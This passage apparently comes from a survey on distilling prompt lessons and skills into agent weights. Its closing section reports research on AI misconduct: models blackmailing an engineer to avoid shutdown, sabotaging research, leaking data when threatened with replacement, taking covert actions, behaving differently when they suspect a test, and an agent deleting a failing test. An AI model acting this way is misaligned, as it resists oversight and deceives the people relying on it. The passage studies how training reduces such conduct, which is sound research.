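Gou and colleagues also tested whether gains build up when the process repeats. In each cycle, the model attempted six games four times each, trained on the results, and then started the next cycle without the old records. The average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 over five cycles, or 20 attempts per game. Since every cycle used the same six games, the test didn't show whether the model would keep old lessons while learning different tasks. When Snell and colleagues reassigned their task numbers, the new training largely replaced the old associations.

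The method needs fewer attempts in the environment but a lot of text from the teacher. The records for the software tasks totaled 61.7 million tokens. Generating one packed sequence per attempt added about 10 million tokens and retained 31.8% of the gain, while generating sixteen added about 172 million and retained 64.8%.

### Training in hints that people wrote

Written advice is closer to what most playbooks contain. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-70B on human-written hints for two sets of tasks, ToolQA and OfficeBench. ToolQA questions require looking things up in databases and documents, and OfficeBench tasks are office jobs involving email, calendars and spreadsheets.

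In the first round, the teacher's prompt contained descriptions of the tools and advice on using them, limited to what each task needed. The student learned to match the teacher's actions using forward KL. Each part of these hints had a 10% chance of staying in the student's prompt, to keep the model paying attention to its prompt, much like the unedited trajectories in SkillCore. Removing every hint gave slightly lower scores on both benchmarks, although the difference on ToolQA was within the margin of error.

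Later rounds targeted the remaining mistakes. The trained agent attempted the tasks without hints, and people looked for patterns in its failures. For example, it failed to remove duplicates when it listed the institutions behind a research paper. A person described the mistake and wrote a short hint, "Remember to remove duplicate institutions." A language model then searched the trajectories for steps with the same mistake. At each of these steps, the teacher used the hint to produce a better action, and the student learned to take that action without the hint.

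| Agent | Hints in prompt | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | Only those for the task | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| Untrained | All hints for the benchmark | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| After round 1 | None | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| After round 2 | None | 95.7% | 87.3% |
| After round 3 | None | 97.9% | 90.3% |

The second row is the fairest comparison for an agent with a long playbook, because in practice nobody sorts the hints for each task in advance. The trained agent beat that row's score after one round. By the third round it had also passed the agent with sorted hints, but it had learned from corrections that the other agent never saw.

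The later rounds used little material. People wrote 36 corrective hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench, and the second round on ToolQA trained on 184 corrected actions. For most later rounds, Alakuijala and colleagues mixed in complete trajectories so that the agent wouldn't lose skills the corrections didn't cover. The trained agent read about 5,600 tokens per ToolQA task, down from about 75,000. The first round took 16 hours on four GPUs, and the next two took less than four hours combined.

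The ToolQA test questions used the same 100 templates as the training questions, with different details. In a separate experiment with new templates, the trained agent scored 86.4%, compared with 74.7% for the untrained agent with all the hints in its prompt. These results are therefore better evidence of transfer than those from the software tasks, although the new questions still used familiar databases and tools. The method also needs people who can diagnose failures, and in these experiments the researchers did this.

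### Separating the lessons from the teacher's ability

A student may improve because its teacher followed good lessons or because its teacher is good at the task. These causes are hardest to tell apart when the teacher is a larger model, whose answers could help the student even without lessons. A team can measure how much the lessons help by training a second student on answers the same teacher wrote without them, then comparing the two students.

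Dong, Zhao and Xu (2026), in *From Execution to Capability*, made this comparison on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems. They collected a 9-billion-parameter model's successes and failures and used another model to turn them into written procedures for tasks such as checking array shapes. A 27-billion-parameter model then solved training problems with and without the procedures. They trained one copy of the smaller model on the guided solutions and another on the unguided ones, using only the final code so that neither copy would see the procedures in the larger model's reasoning.

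The table shows how many test problems each version of the smaller model solved, with no procedures in its prompt.

| Smaller model | Source of training material (35) | Used to choose settings (15) | Untouched (30) | All (80) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Trained on unguided solutions | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Trained on guided solutions | 9 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

The model trained on guided solutions did better in every group, but only by five problems in total, which could easily be due to chance. Only one of the five comes from problems that weren't used to develop the method. On the smaller steps within those 30 problems, both trained models did slightly worse than the untrained one. The guided training set was also a little larger, with 2,095 examples against 1,985. Other experiments should copy the design, but the result is only weak evidence that the lessons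 themselves helped.

Putting the procedures in the smaller model's prompt left its total at seven problems, while the larger model improved from 12 to 17. Dong and colleagues conclude that a small model may be unable to apply abstract advice but can still learn from worked solutions based on it. If so, a team that tests a lesson in the student's prompt could reject one that would be worth training into its weights. Retained gain is also undefined here because the gain from prompting the student is zero.

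This kind of control would be especially useful for the 494 new software tasks, because training on any careful solutions might have produced part of the small improvement.

### Mistakes that the teacher rarely makes

Off-policy distillation can teach behaviour the student never shows by itself. Hao and colleagues picked mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. Training the model on a teacher's solutions substantially improved its results on those problems and on a separate set that was just as hard for it. An agent that never runs the failing test first can therefore still learn to do so.

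The weakness is exposure bias. A teacher that always runs the test first will seldom edit the wrong file and find that the test still fails. The student learns from the teacher's trajectories, so it sees few examples of what to do after that mistake, but it will sometimes make the mistake when it works alone. In a long task, one unfamiliar situation can lead to another.

Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) tested a remedy in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*. Their teacher and student started as the same model, but only the teacher saw written guidance on strategies, tool use and common errors. In one version, the student trained on complete teacher trajectories. In another, the student attempted the task itself, and the teacher wrote the next action at points along the student's trajectory. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rates on test tasks without the guidance. WebShop is a simulated online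 shop.

| Training | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.2% | 7.0% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Complete teacher trajectories | 81.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Teacher's actions from the student's trajectories | 81.1% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 73.3% |

Both versions produced very large gains. The second had the highest success rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, usually by a few points. In samples of the training data, 83% to 85% of the second version's examples contained an uncorrected earlier mistake, compared with 14% to 19% of examples from complete teacher trajectories. When Gao and colleagues restarted trained models in the middle of failed attempts, those trained on the student's trajectories were also the best at recovering.

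One-step branching probably shares some of this advantage, because its histories come from the model's own earlier attempts. But these histories date from before training, so they can't include new kinds of mistakes the student makes as it changes. Gao and colleagues collected fresh student trajectories after every round, which requires running the tasks again. For the coding agent, a team could do the same by letting the partly trained student work on new bugs, finding the points where it has just edited the wrong line, and asking the teacher what to do from there.

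## Training on the model's own attempts without the rules

Exposure bias is the mismatch between the situations in a teacher's trajectories and those the student reaches on its own, and it grows with the length of the task. If the trained coding agent does something the teacher wouldn't at 2% of its steps, it gets through all 50 steps of a task without doing so only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

On-policy context distillation avoids the mismatch by having the student write all of the training text. The teacher only supplies probabilities for that text.

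### How the teacher scores an attempt

Ye and colleagues published On-Policy Context Distillation in February 2026. For the coding agent, it would work like this:

1. The student attempts to fix a bug without the lessons.
2. The software gives the teacher the lessons, the bug report and the student's attempt. The teacher writes nothing. At every point in the attempt, the software records the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the possible next tokens.
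3. At each point, the software computes the reverse KL between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.
4. Training changes the student's weights to lower the average.
5. The updated student attempts new bugs, and the cycle repeats.

The loss is

L = average over the student's attempts of (1/n) Σₜ KL( S(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ T(· | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the task, c is the lessons, and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the student's attempt. S and T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Ye and colleagues approximate each KL term using the student's 256 most likely tokens.

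In the running example, the student runs the failing test first with probability 0.1 and the teacher does so with probability 0.8, so most of the student's attempts start with an edit. Training on these attempts still moves the student towards running the test, because the teacher's probabilities at the first step cover both options. Reinforcement learning would get less from the same attempts, because it usually has only one score for each. But once the student has edited the discount function, the teacher can only score what the student does next. It can't show what to do with the test's error message, because no test has run.

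### Results on mathematics and two games

Ye and colleagues had a model work through 30 problems without seeing the right answers and write general advice after each one. They repeated this ten times and saved the growing list of advice after every problem, which gave 300 playbooks. One set of experiments used playbooks drawn at random, and another used the playbook that scored best on separate tasks. A frozen copy of the untrained model then served as the teacher for 50 training steps.

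The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved. In Frozen Lake, the model crosses a 3-by-3 grid with two holes, and in Sokoban it pushes a box to a target.

| Task and model | Playbook | Untrained | Lessons in prompt | Off-policy | On-policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Best | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
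| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Random | 6.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Best | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Best | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

On-policy training did better than off-policy training every time, but only by 1.2 to 3.6 points. Each game had 128 test tasks, so with the best playbooks, on-policy training led by four tasks on Frozen Lake and three on Sokoban. Ye and colleagues saved the model every two steps and reported the version with the highest test score, which favours the trained models over the untrained one with lessons in its prompt.

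On Frozen Lake, the quality of the lessons mattered more than who wrote the training text. Using the best playbook instead of a random one raised the on-policy score by 11.8 points, more than three times the gap between the two training methods. On mathematics, filtering added only 1.2 points.

In six further comparisons, Ye and colleagues trained system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) into the weights, for medical questions and for detecting harmful text. On-policy training scored higher in five of them, by 1.1 to 5.3 points.

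Freezing the teacher's weights raised the Sokoban score from 18.8 to 53.9. Without freezing, the teacher shares the student's weights as they change, so if training makes the student worse, it makes the teacher worse too.

### Two games where it failed

But on-policy training did much worse than Experience Distillation, an off-policy method, when Gou and colleagues compared it with their own method. On the text games Balances and Detective, on-policy training retained 9.1% and 0.4% of the gain from having the record of earlier attempts in the prompt. Experience Distillation retained 96.7% and 98.4% with the same amount of computing.

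The trained model also wavered before acting. At the start of Detective, a police chief hands the player a paper and asks them to read it. The model went back and forth on whether to take the paper or read it, wrote "wait" many times, and finally took it. In Balances, it cycled through generic commands before examining some furniture. Gou and colleagues suspect that a student without the record rarely reaches the situations where the record would help, so the teacher rarely scores the decisions that matter.

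Their comparison changed two things at once, however, because the off-policy version used forward KL and the on-policy version reverse KL. Reverse KL may be a problem in itself. Take a choice between two acts, where the teacher picks the right one with probability q and the student with probability p. Training adjusts the student's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the slope of each loss shows how hard it pushes:

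Forward KL: p − q

Reverse KL: p(1 − p) × [ ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)) ]

With q = 0.8 and p = 0.1, the slopes are −0.70 for forward KL and −0.32 for reverse KL, so both losses push the student firmly towards the right act. With p = 0.001, the student is further from q, but the slopes are −0.80 and −0.008, so reverse KL pushes about a hundred times more weakly than forward KL.

### Steps that the student never reaches

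Hao and colleagues tested the explanation directly in October 2026. They had three models attempt each mathematics problem 128 times and grouped the problems by how often each model succeeded. Then they trained the models on 100 problems from each group, either on-policy or off-policy. The teacher received hints drawn from a reference solution.

On-policy training did better than off-policy training on problems the model already solved more than 60% of the time. Below that, the advantage disappeared, and off-policy training became clearly better as the success rate fell. On problems a model had failed in all 128 attempts, on-policy training achieved very little. Training for longer didn't close the gap.

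For example, suppose a lesson for the coding agent has three steps: run the failing test, open the file named in the error message, and look for the fault there before editing anything. Without the lesson, the agent takes each step with probability 0.1 if it has taken the previous ones, so it reaches the third decision in only 1% of attempts (0.1 × 0.1). In 1,000 attempts, the teacher can score the first decision 1,000 times, the second about 100 times and the third only about 10 times.

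The student therefore has to learn the steps in order. In the table, training raises the probability of one step at a time from 0.1 to 0.8.

| Steps learned so far | Attempts that reach step 2 | Attempts that reach step 3 | Attempts that complete all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Step 1 | 80% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 80% | 64% | 6.4% |
| All three | 80% | 64% | 51.2% |

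A teacher that takes each step with probability 0.8 reaches step 3 in 64% of its attempts, so off-policy training can teach all three steps from the start.

If this account is right, longer behaviours should take longer to learn on-policy. Hao and colleagues tested this with invented facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour", whose answers were 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens long. A model trained off-policy learned answers of every length quickly. With on-policy training, the model learned the 4-token answers first, then the longer ones in order of length, and the 32-token answers still lagged after 200 passes through the data. This pattern matches the prediction, though there were only eight facts of each length.

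A low success rate before training is only a rough warning sign. Training worked on Frozen Lake even though the untrained model solved only 6.3% of the tasks. An attempt there lasts at most five rounds on a tiny grid, so even poor play reaches many of the relevant situations. An attempt at Detective can take 100 steps, and much of what can be learned from its record is specific to that game. A better check is how often the student reaches the point where each step of the lesson applies.

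### Gains that don't come from the lesson

A higher score after on-policy training doesn't prove that the model has learned the lesson. Hao and colleagues replaced the teacher's reference solutions with general instructions unrelated to the particular problem. The table shows how much each version of the training raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics.

| What the teacher had in its prompt | Gain in points |
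| --- | --- |
| An instruction to keep reasoning brief | 17.5 |
| An instruction to pick one approach and stick to it | 16.9 |
| The correct solution | 10.6 |
| An instruction to question every step | 1.7 |

The student also improved substantially when the teacher's prompt contained solutions to other problems. The instructions that helped most made the teacher's next token more predictable, so the student may simply have learned to be more decisive. A team that uses on-policy training to teach a model its playbook should therefore train a second copy with irrelevant advice in the teacher's prompt and compare the two. Becoming more decisive could also make a model express less doubt, which the team should test separately.

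### Rewriting only the part that went wrong

Hao and colleagues' remedy, Localized Context Distillation, has the teacher write a short passage in the middle of the student's attempt:

1. The student attempts the task without lessons.
2. The same model reads the attempt together with feedback on it, marks the passage that went wrong, and writes a hint for that passage.
3. The software keeps everything the student wrote before the marked passage. The teacher, with the hint in its prompt, rewrites the passage and stops.
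4. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on the new passage without the hint.
5. The updated student makes fresh attempts.

If the coding agent opens the discount function and edits it without running the test, the marked passage is the edit. The teacher continues from the opened function and runs the test instead. The student then practises an action it might never have tried, starting from a situation it actually reaches.

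The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores. The mathematics and programming rows show averages over several benchmarks, and the others show the percentage of tasks completed. In the off-policy method used here, the teacher revises whole attempts by the student.

| Tasks | Untrained | Off-policy | On-policy | Localized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 31.8 | 41.1 | 42.4 | 48.0 |
| Programming problems | 13.0 | 14.6 | 13.7 | 17.2 |
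| WebShop | 18.0 | 43.4 | 23.4 | 52.4 |
| ALFWorld | 22.9 | 18.4 | 24.4 | 33.1 |

WebShop fits the explanation well. The untrained model rarely completed a purchase correctly, and on-policy training added only 5.4 points, while off-policy training added 25.4. On ALFWorld, though, off-policy training made the model worse, so a low starting score doesn't guarantee that the teacher's text will help.

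Scores fell when the teacher started rewriting at a random point instead of at the right passage, and also when it finished the whole attempt instead of stopping earlier. The second result is more surprising, because the student then had more of the teacher's text to learn from.

On the three benchmarks where Hao and colleagues tried both directions of KL, the localized method also came out ahead with either one. Reverse KL evidently doesn't prevent a student from learning new behaviour when the training text contains it, so the missing situations are probably the main reason for the failure on Balances and Detective.

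The remedy depends on feedback good enough to locate the mistake. The feedback was a reference solution for mathematics problems, and an official explanation plus test results for programming problems. On WebShop, it was a list of which of the customer's requirements the purchase had met. If a bug tracker recorded only "still broken", finding the passage to rewrite would be much harder.

### Reminders for a coding agent

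In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to the running example. They examined Qwen3.5-4B's attempts at 200 software tasks and counted 446 cases in which the model mishandled information it already had, for instance by ignoring a tool's error message or failing to check an edit properly.

The student works without reminders, and a program tests its fix. If the fix passes, the student trains on its own attempt with SFT. If it fails, the software writes reminders for the teacher, which then scores the failed attempt using reverse KL. One reminder is based on the final test results and stays in the teacher's prompt throughout. Others concern a single observation, such as an error message, and appear only while the teacher scores the next decision, because a reminder to read an error from step 12 would distract the teacher at step 40.

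Before this stage, Luo and colleagues trained the model on 8,000 successful coding trajectories and 2,000 examples of following reminders. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved on three software benchmarks, with no reminders in the prompt.

| Training so far | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.6 | 44.4 |
| Coding trajectories | 39.3 | 47.9 |
| Coding trajectories and reminder-following | 41.6 | 50.5 |
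| All of the above, then on-policy training | 47.9 | 55.9 |

The smaller model's mishandled cases fell from 446 to 222. Just before on-policy training, adding reminders to the 4B model's prompt raised its average by 4.9 points. The training raised it by 6.3 points, about 1.3 times as much. Some of the gain from training must come from the model's practice on its own successes. No version trained on those successes alone, so it isn't clear how much the reminders contributed.

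The untrained 4B model already solved half of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, one of the three benchmarks, so on-policy training had many reasonable attempts to learn from, unlike on Detective.

The preparation also matters because a teacher can only pass on rules it follows. The model acted on 49.3% of the reminders in its prompt after the coding stage, and on 77.1% after practice in following reminders. Skipping that practice lowered the 4B model's final average from 47.9 to 44.3.

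### Withdrawing the skills during reinforcement learning

The methods so far use a teacher to identify which tokens would have been better for the student. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher if a program can score the attempts. The lessons can instead help the model from its own prompt early in training and be removed before the end. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares this process to Anderson's account of human learning.

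Their reinforcement learning builds on GRPO, a common method in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets positive or negative credit according to how far its score is above or below the group's average.

SKILL0 adds a schedule for removing skills, which it keeps in files grouped by type of task. For ALFWorld there are six files, covering jobs such as heating or cleaning an object. Training has three stages that allow at most six, three and zero files in the prompt. The choice of files works as follows:

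1. Before training, the researchers match each file to a set of validation tasks of the same type.
2. Every ten training steps, the software measures the model's success on each set with and without skills. The difference is the file's helpfulness.
3. The software drops any file whose helpfulness is zero or negative, ranks the rest, and keeps as many of the best as the current stage allows.
4. In the last stage, the model practises with no skills at all.

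If a debugging file raised the coding agent's success rate from 40% to 55%, its helpfulness would be 15 percentage points, and the file would probably be kept for the second stage. A file on code formatting that made no difference to the success rate would be removed at the first check.

On ALFWorld, the files' helpfulness rose and then fell during training. The untrained model couldn't make much use of them. It then learned to follow them, and finally it did about as well without them.

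The best evidence for withdrawing the files during training is that versions that kept them all throughout lost 12 to 13 points of success on ALFWorld when tested without them. With the withdrawal schedule, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 86.3% with the files and 87.9% without them. When the files to keep were chosen at random instead of by helpfulness, the score without files fell to 62.9%.

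G would be about 11 here, because the skills raised the untrained model's score only from 17.6% to 23.8%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from practice, so SKILL0 should be compared with reinforcement learning that never used skills. Lu and colleagues compare it with AgentOCR, which also saves tokens by showing the model its history as an image.

| Test, without skills in the prompt | AgentOCR, 3B | SKILL0, 3B | AgentOCR, 7B | SKILL0, 7B |
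| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 78.2 | 87.9 | 81.2 | 89.8 |
| WebShop | 56.3 | 66.4 | 59.3 | 74.2 |
| Questions that require search | 34.2 | 40.8 | 40.1 | 44.4 |

For the 3B model, almost all of the average gain on search questions comes from one of the seven question sets, Bamboogle, where the score rose from 24.0 to 63.7. Scores on the other six changed by 3 points or less.

### Giving more credit for success without the skill

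At any point in SKILL0's training, all attempts at a task have the same skills in the prompt, so a success that depended on a skill earns the same credit as one that would have happened without it. *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running some attempts at each task with the skill and some without it.

Suppose the coding agent attempts a bug eight times. With the debugging skill, it succeeds in three of four attempts, and without it, in one of four. GRPO treats all eight alike and gives every success +1 and every failure −1. SKILLC adds a correction. It compares each attempt only with others that had the same prompt, then shifts credit from the attempts with the skill to those without it, in proportion to the gap in success (here 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5). With the published settings, and ignoring some smoothing, the credits become:

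| Attempt | GRPO | SKILLC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success without the skill | +1.00 | +1.89 |
| Success with the skill | +1.00 | +1.03 |
| Failure without the skill | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Failure with the skill | −1.00 | −1.89 |

The unaided success now counts for nearly twice as much as the aided one. As the gap closes, the shift in credit falls to zero. SKILLC permanently retires a skill once the measured gap falls below zero.

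He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SIRI*, start without any written skills and have the agent produce its own. Training has three phases:

1. The model practises with ordinary reinforcement learning until it has enough successes.
2. It summarises its successes as short skills, each with a condition and a strategy. The software tests every skill by comparing attempts with and without it, promotes those that help, and retires those that don't.
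3. Where attempts with skills beat attempts without them, the model learns to take the same actions with no skills in its prompt. Actions that earned more credit count for more, and the loss ignores the accompanying reasoning.

The last phase is a form of off-policy distillation, because its target actions come from attempts made with the skills in the prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues alongside it.

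On WebShop, He and colleagues' model scored 80.5% with its skills and 71.9% without them at the end of the second phase. Practising with skills had therefore taught the model to use them, but hardly improved its unaided performance. After the third phase, it scored 81.3% without them. When Gemini 3 Flash, rather than the agent, wrote the skills, learning was faster at first, but the final results were similar.

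The next table compares results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with no skills in the prompt. GiGPO is a version of GRPO that also gives credit to individual steps by comparing actions that different attempts took in the same situation.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| On-policy self-distillation alone | 32.8 | 2.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation with GRPO | 80.4 | 76.5 |
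| GRPO, no skills | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, no skills | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| SKILL0, rerun by Lin and colleagues | 85.9 | 70.9 |
| SKILLC | 90.6 | 74.0 |
| SIRI | 93.0 | 81.3 |

Lin and colleagues report that SKILLC beat SKILL0 by 4.7 points on ALFWorld and 3.1 on WebShop. But Lu and colleagues had reported 89.8 on ALFWorld and 74.2 on WebShop for a 7B model that reads images, and SKILLC's lead would almost disappear against those scores. The gains from SKILLC were also uneven. Success at the ALFWorld chore of placing two objects rose from 55.5% to 88.9%, while success at the simplest chore fell from 100% to 88.5%. With its extra attempts, SKILLC used about 30% more computing than GRPO.

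GiGPO matches SKILLC on ALFWorld without using skills, so crediting individual steps more accurately can help as much as written advice. SIRI allows a clearer comparison because it builds on GiGPO. Its skills and extra training phases added 2.2 points over GiGPO on ALFWorld and 8.5 on WebShop. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they added 0.8 and 7.7 points.

The self-distillation rows are consistent with Hao and colleagues' experiments. On a model that rarely succeeded, on-policy distillation alone raised the score slightly on ALFWorld but lowered it on WebShop. Combining it with GRPO gave higher scores than GRPO alone on both.

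Reinforcement learning with withdrawn skills rewards success at the task and not obedience, which is a drawback for a team that cares about a particular rule. If the coding agent can fix most practice bugs without running the failing test first, training will let the habit of running it first fade along with the written rule. To keep the habit, the team would have to include in the score whether the agent ran the test first.

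### Choosing a method

Before training, a team can run about 100 attempts with the lesson in the prompt and 100 without it, and count how many reach each step of the lesson. The counts suggest what to do:

- **The model often ignores the lesson in its prompt.** Reword the lesson or train the model to follow reminders first. Otherwise the teacher has little to pass on.
- **Attempts without the lesson regularly reach its last step.** Use on-policy distillation with a frozen or rarely updated teacher. The 60% threshold from the mathematics experiments is a rough guide at best.
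- **Attempts without the lesson rarely or never get that far.** Train on the teacher's trajectories, or have the teacher rewrite the faulty parts of the student's attempts. Switch to on-policy distillation once the missing steps start to appear.
- **A program can score attempts reliably, and attempts are cheap.** Consider reinforcement learning that withdraws the skills, and compare it with the same training without skills.

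On-policy distillation can probably teach the lesson "Run the failing test before you edit the code" directly, because the choice comes up early in every attempt and the agent already gets it right 10% of the time. If the lesson also covers how to trace the error through several files, the team should start with examples written by the teacher.

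## Rules of conduct and the reasons for them

The rule about failing tests covers one kind of task, and a program can check whether an agent followed it. Developers also train in rules of conduct, such as not deceiving users, which an agent has to follow even in situations nobody thought to include in the training data. Suppose the coding agent can't fix the checkout total and notices that deleting the failing test would remove the error. If all its training examples of honesty come from conversations with customers, it may delete the test. Several research teams have therefore trained models on the reasons for a rule as well as examples of following it, hoping the models can apply the reasons where they have no example to copy.

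### Showing the rules, then removing them

An early version of this idea is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to train safety policies into its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related request, put the relevant policies in the model's prompt and let it reason about them before it answers. A second model that can see the policies filters out poor results.
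3. Delete the policies from the prompts, then use SFT to train the model on its own reasoning and answers.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a judge that can see the policies.

Steps 2 and 3 are context distillation with safety policies as the lessons. OpenAI keeps the reasoning that refers to the deleted policies, because the model is supposed to recall them and reason from them. A team distilling a playbook would usually remove such reasoning. In one example, a user asks in an encoded message how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing, and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

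In 2025, researchers used the method to train o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) cites a fall in covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 tests unlike the training data, and a rise from 2.3% to 4.5% in how often the model remarked that it might be in a test. Models take fewer covert actions when they suspect a test, so some of the drop may come from the model getting better at recognizing tests.

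Smaller models can learn the reasoning without fully adopting the behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six student models of up to 14 billion parameters on policy-based reasoning written by other models. The students still gave some unsafe answers after reasoning about the request, but often answered safely when they tried the same request again. Internally, the unsafe answers were more similar to the untrained student's answers than the safe ones were. Training had apparently made the students' original behaviour less likely without eliminating it.

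### Correct behaviour with and without reasons

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of training on reasons. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mostly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model may have fallen back on what it had learned about AIs from fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

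Honeypots are scenarios that test a model for misconduct by offering it a harmful way to reach its goal. In three of these, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts of correct behaviour in similar scenarios and trained the model on them with SFT. All the transcripts had passed a check that the assistant had not taken the harmful option, but the training lowered the rate only to 15%.

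They then added temporary instructions to the prompt while generating the transcripts and removed them before training. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and stay within the rules, while arguing against any it found unjust. The assistant refused the harmful option with or without the instructions, but with them it discussed its ethical obligations at greater length. Training on the transcripts generated with the instructions lowered the rate to about 3%.

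| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful option taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Correct behaviour in near-copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, generated with temporary instructions | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because training on the advice data changed what the model did as an agent, even though it takes no actions in those conversations. The user faces the dilemma, and the assistant only talks about it. In one transcript, a security engineer at a power company asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act more widely without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, explains why the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

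Claude itself wrote the advice data in six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, into sections.
2. Invent a difficult situation related to a section.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review and improve the message.
5. Generate an answer with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show the conversation and the relevant section to a new copy of Claude, which rewrites the answer to fit the constitution better.

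Without step 4, the rate of harmful actions was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without step 6, it was 19%, so training on the unrevised answers was hardly better than no training.

The advice data also gave the best overall result on a broader automated test of misconduct. Training on near-copies of the honeypots is risky because it can improve the honeypot score without making the model behave better in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios.

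### Documents and stories about a constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also tried synthetic document training. They fine-tuned models on generated blog posts, papers, podcast transcripts and other texts about the constitution, followed by ordinary chat data. Training on a large set of these documents and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result can't be compared directly with the 1% for the advice data, which is an average over three honeypots and comes from a different starting model.

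Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and the narration explained how the AI made its decisions, set boundaries or stayed calm. The stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have the same effect.

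Models learned the facts less well when the documents were turned into conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values. This may be because models get most of their knowledge from documents in pretraining, while chat data mainly teaches them how to use that knowledge.

### Identical examples, different values

Documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on documents about its specification (a document like the constitution) before fine-tuning it on examples of the behaviour. Midtraining is training between pretraining and fine-tuning.

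In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different documents, then on identical chats that taught both the same preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second's by a liking for American things. After the chat training, the first copy preferred cheaper art, clothes and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

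The coding agent's training data are just as ambiguous if every trajectory opens with a test run. Documents explaining that the agent runs the test to gather evidence might teach it to reproduce a bug some other way when no test covers it.

The cheese result is not very robust, however. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated it with six models. Documents praising American products could make a model more pro-American by themselves, so they calculated how much the documents changed the effect of the cheese chats:

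interaction = (both − chats only) − (documents only − neither)

Each term is the model's score for the value. A positive interaction means the chats moved the model further towards the value when it had read the documents first. Of 12 combinations of model and value, six showed a clear positive interaction, one was borderline and five showed none. For Llama, the interaction was 0.16 for American values and −0.04 for affordability, which is indistinguishable from zero. Each combination was trained only once, and parts of the original method had to be reconstructed.

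Midtraining had larger effects on misconduct. Li and colleagues wrote a specification that explained why fear of being replaced can distort an agent's judgment. They midtrained two Qwen models on documents about the specification, then fine-tuned them on single-turn conversations. In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and had a chance to leak data or endanger an employee. Baines and colleagues later measured the released models again.

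| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, repeated | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

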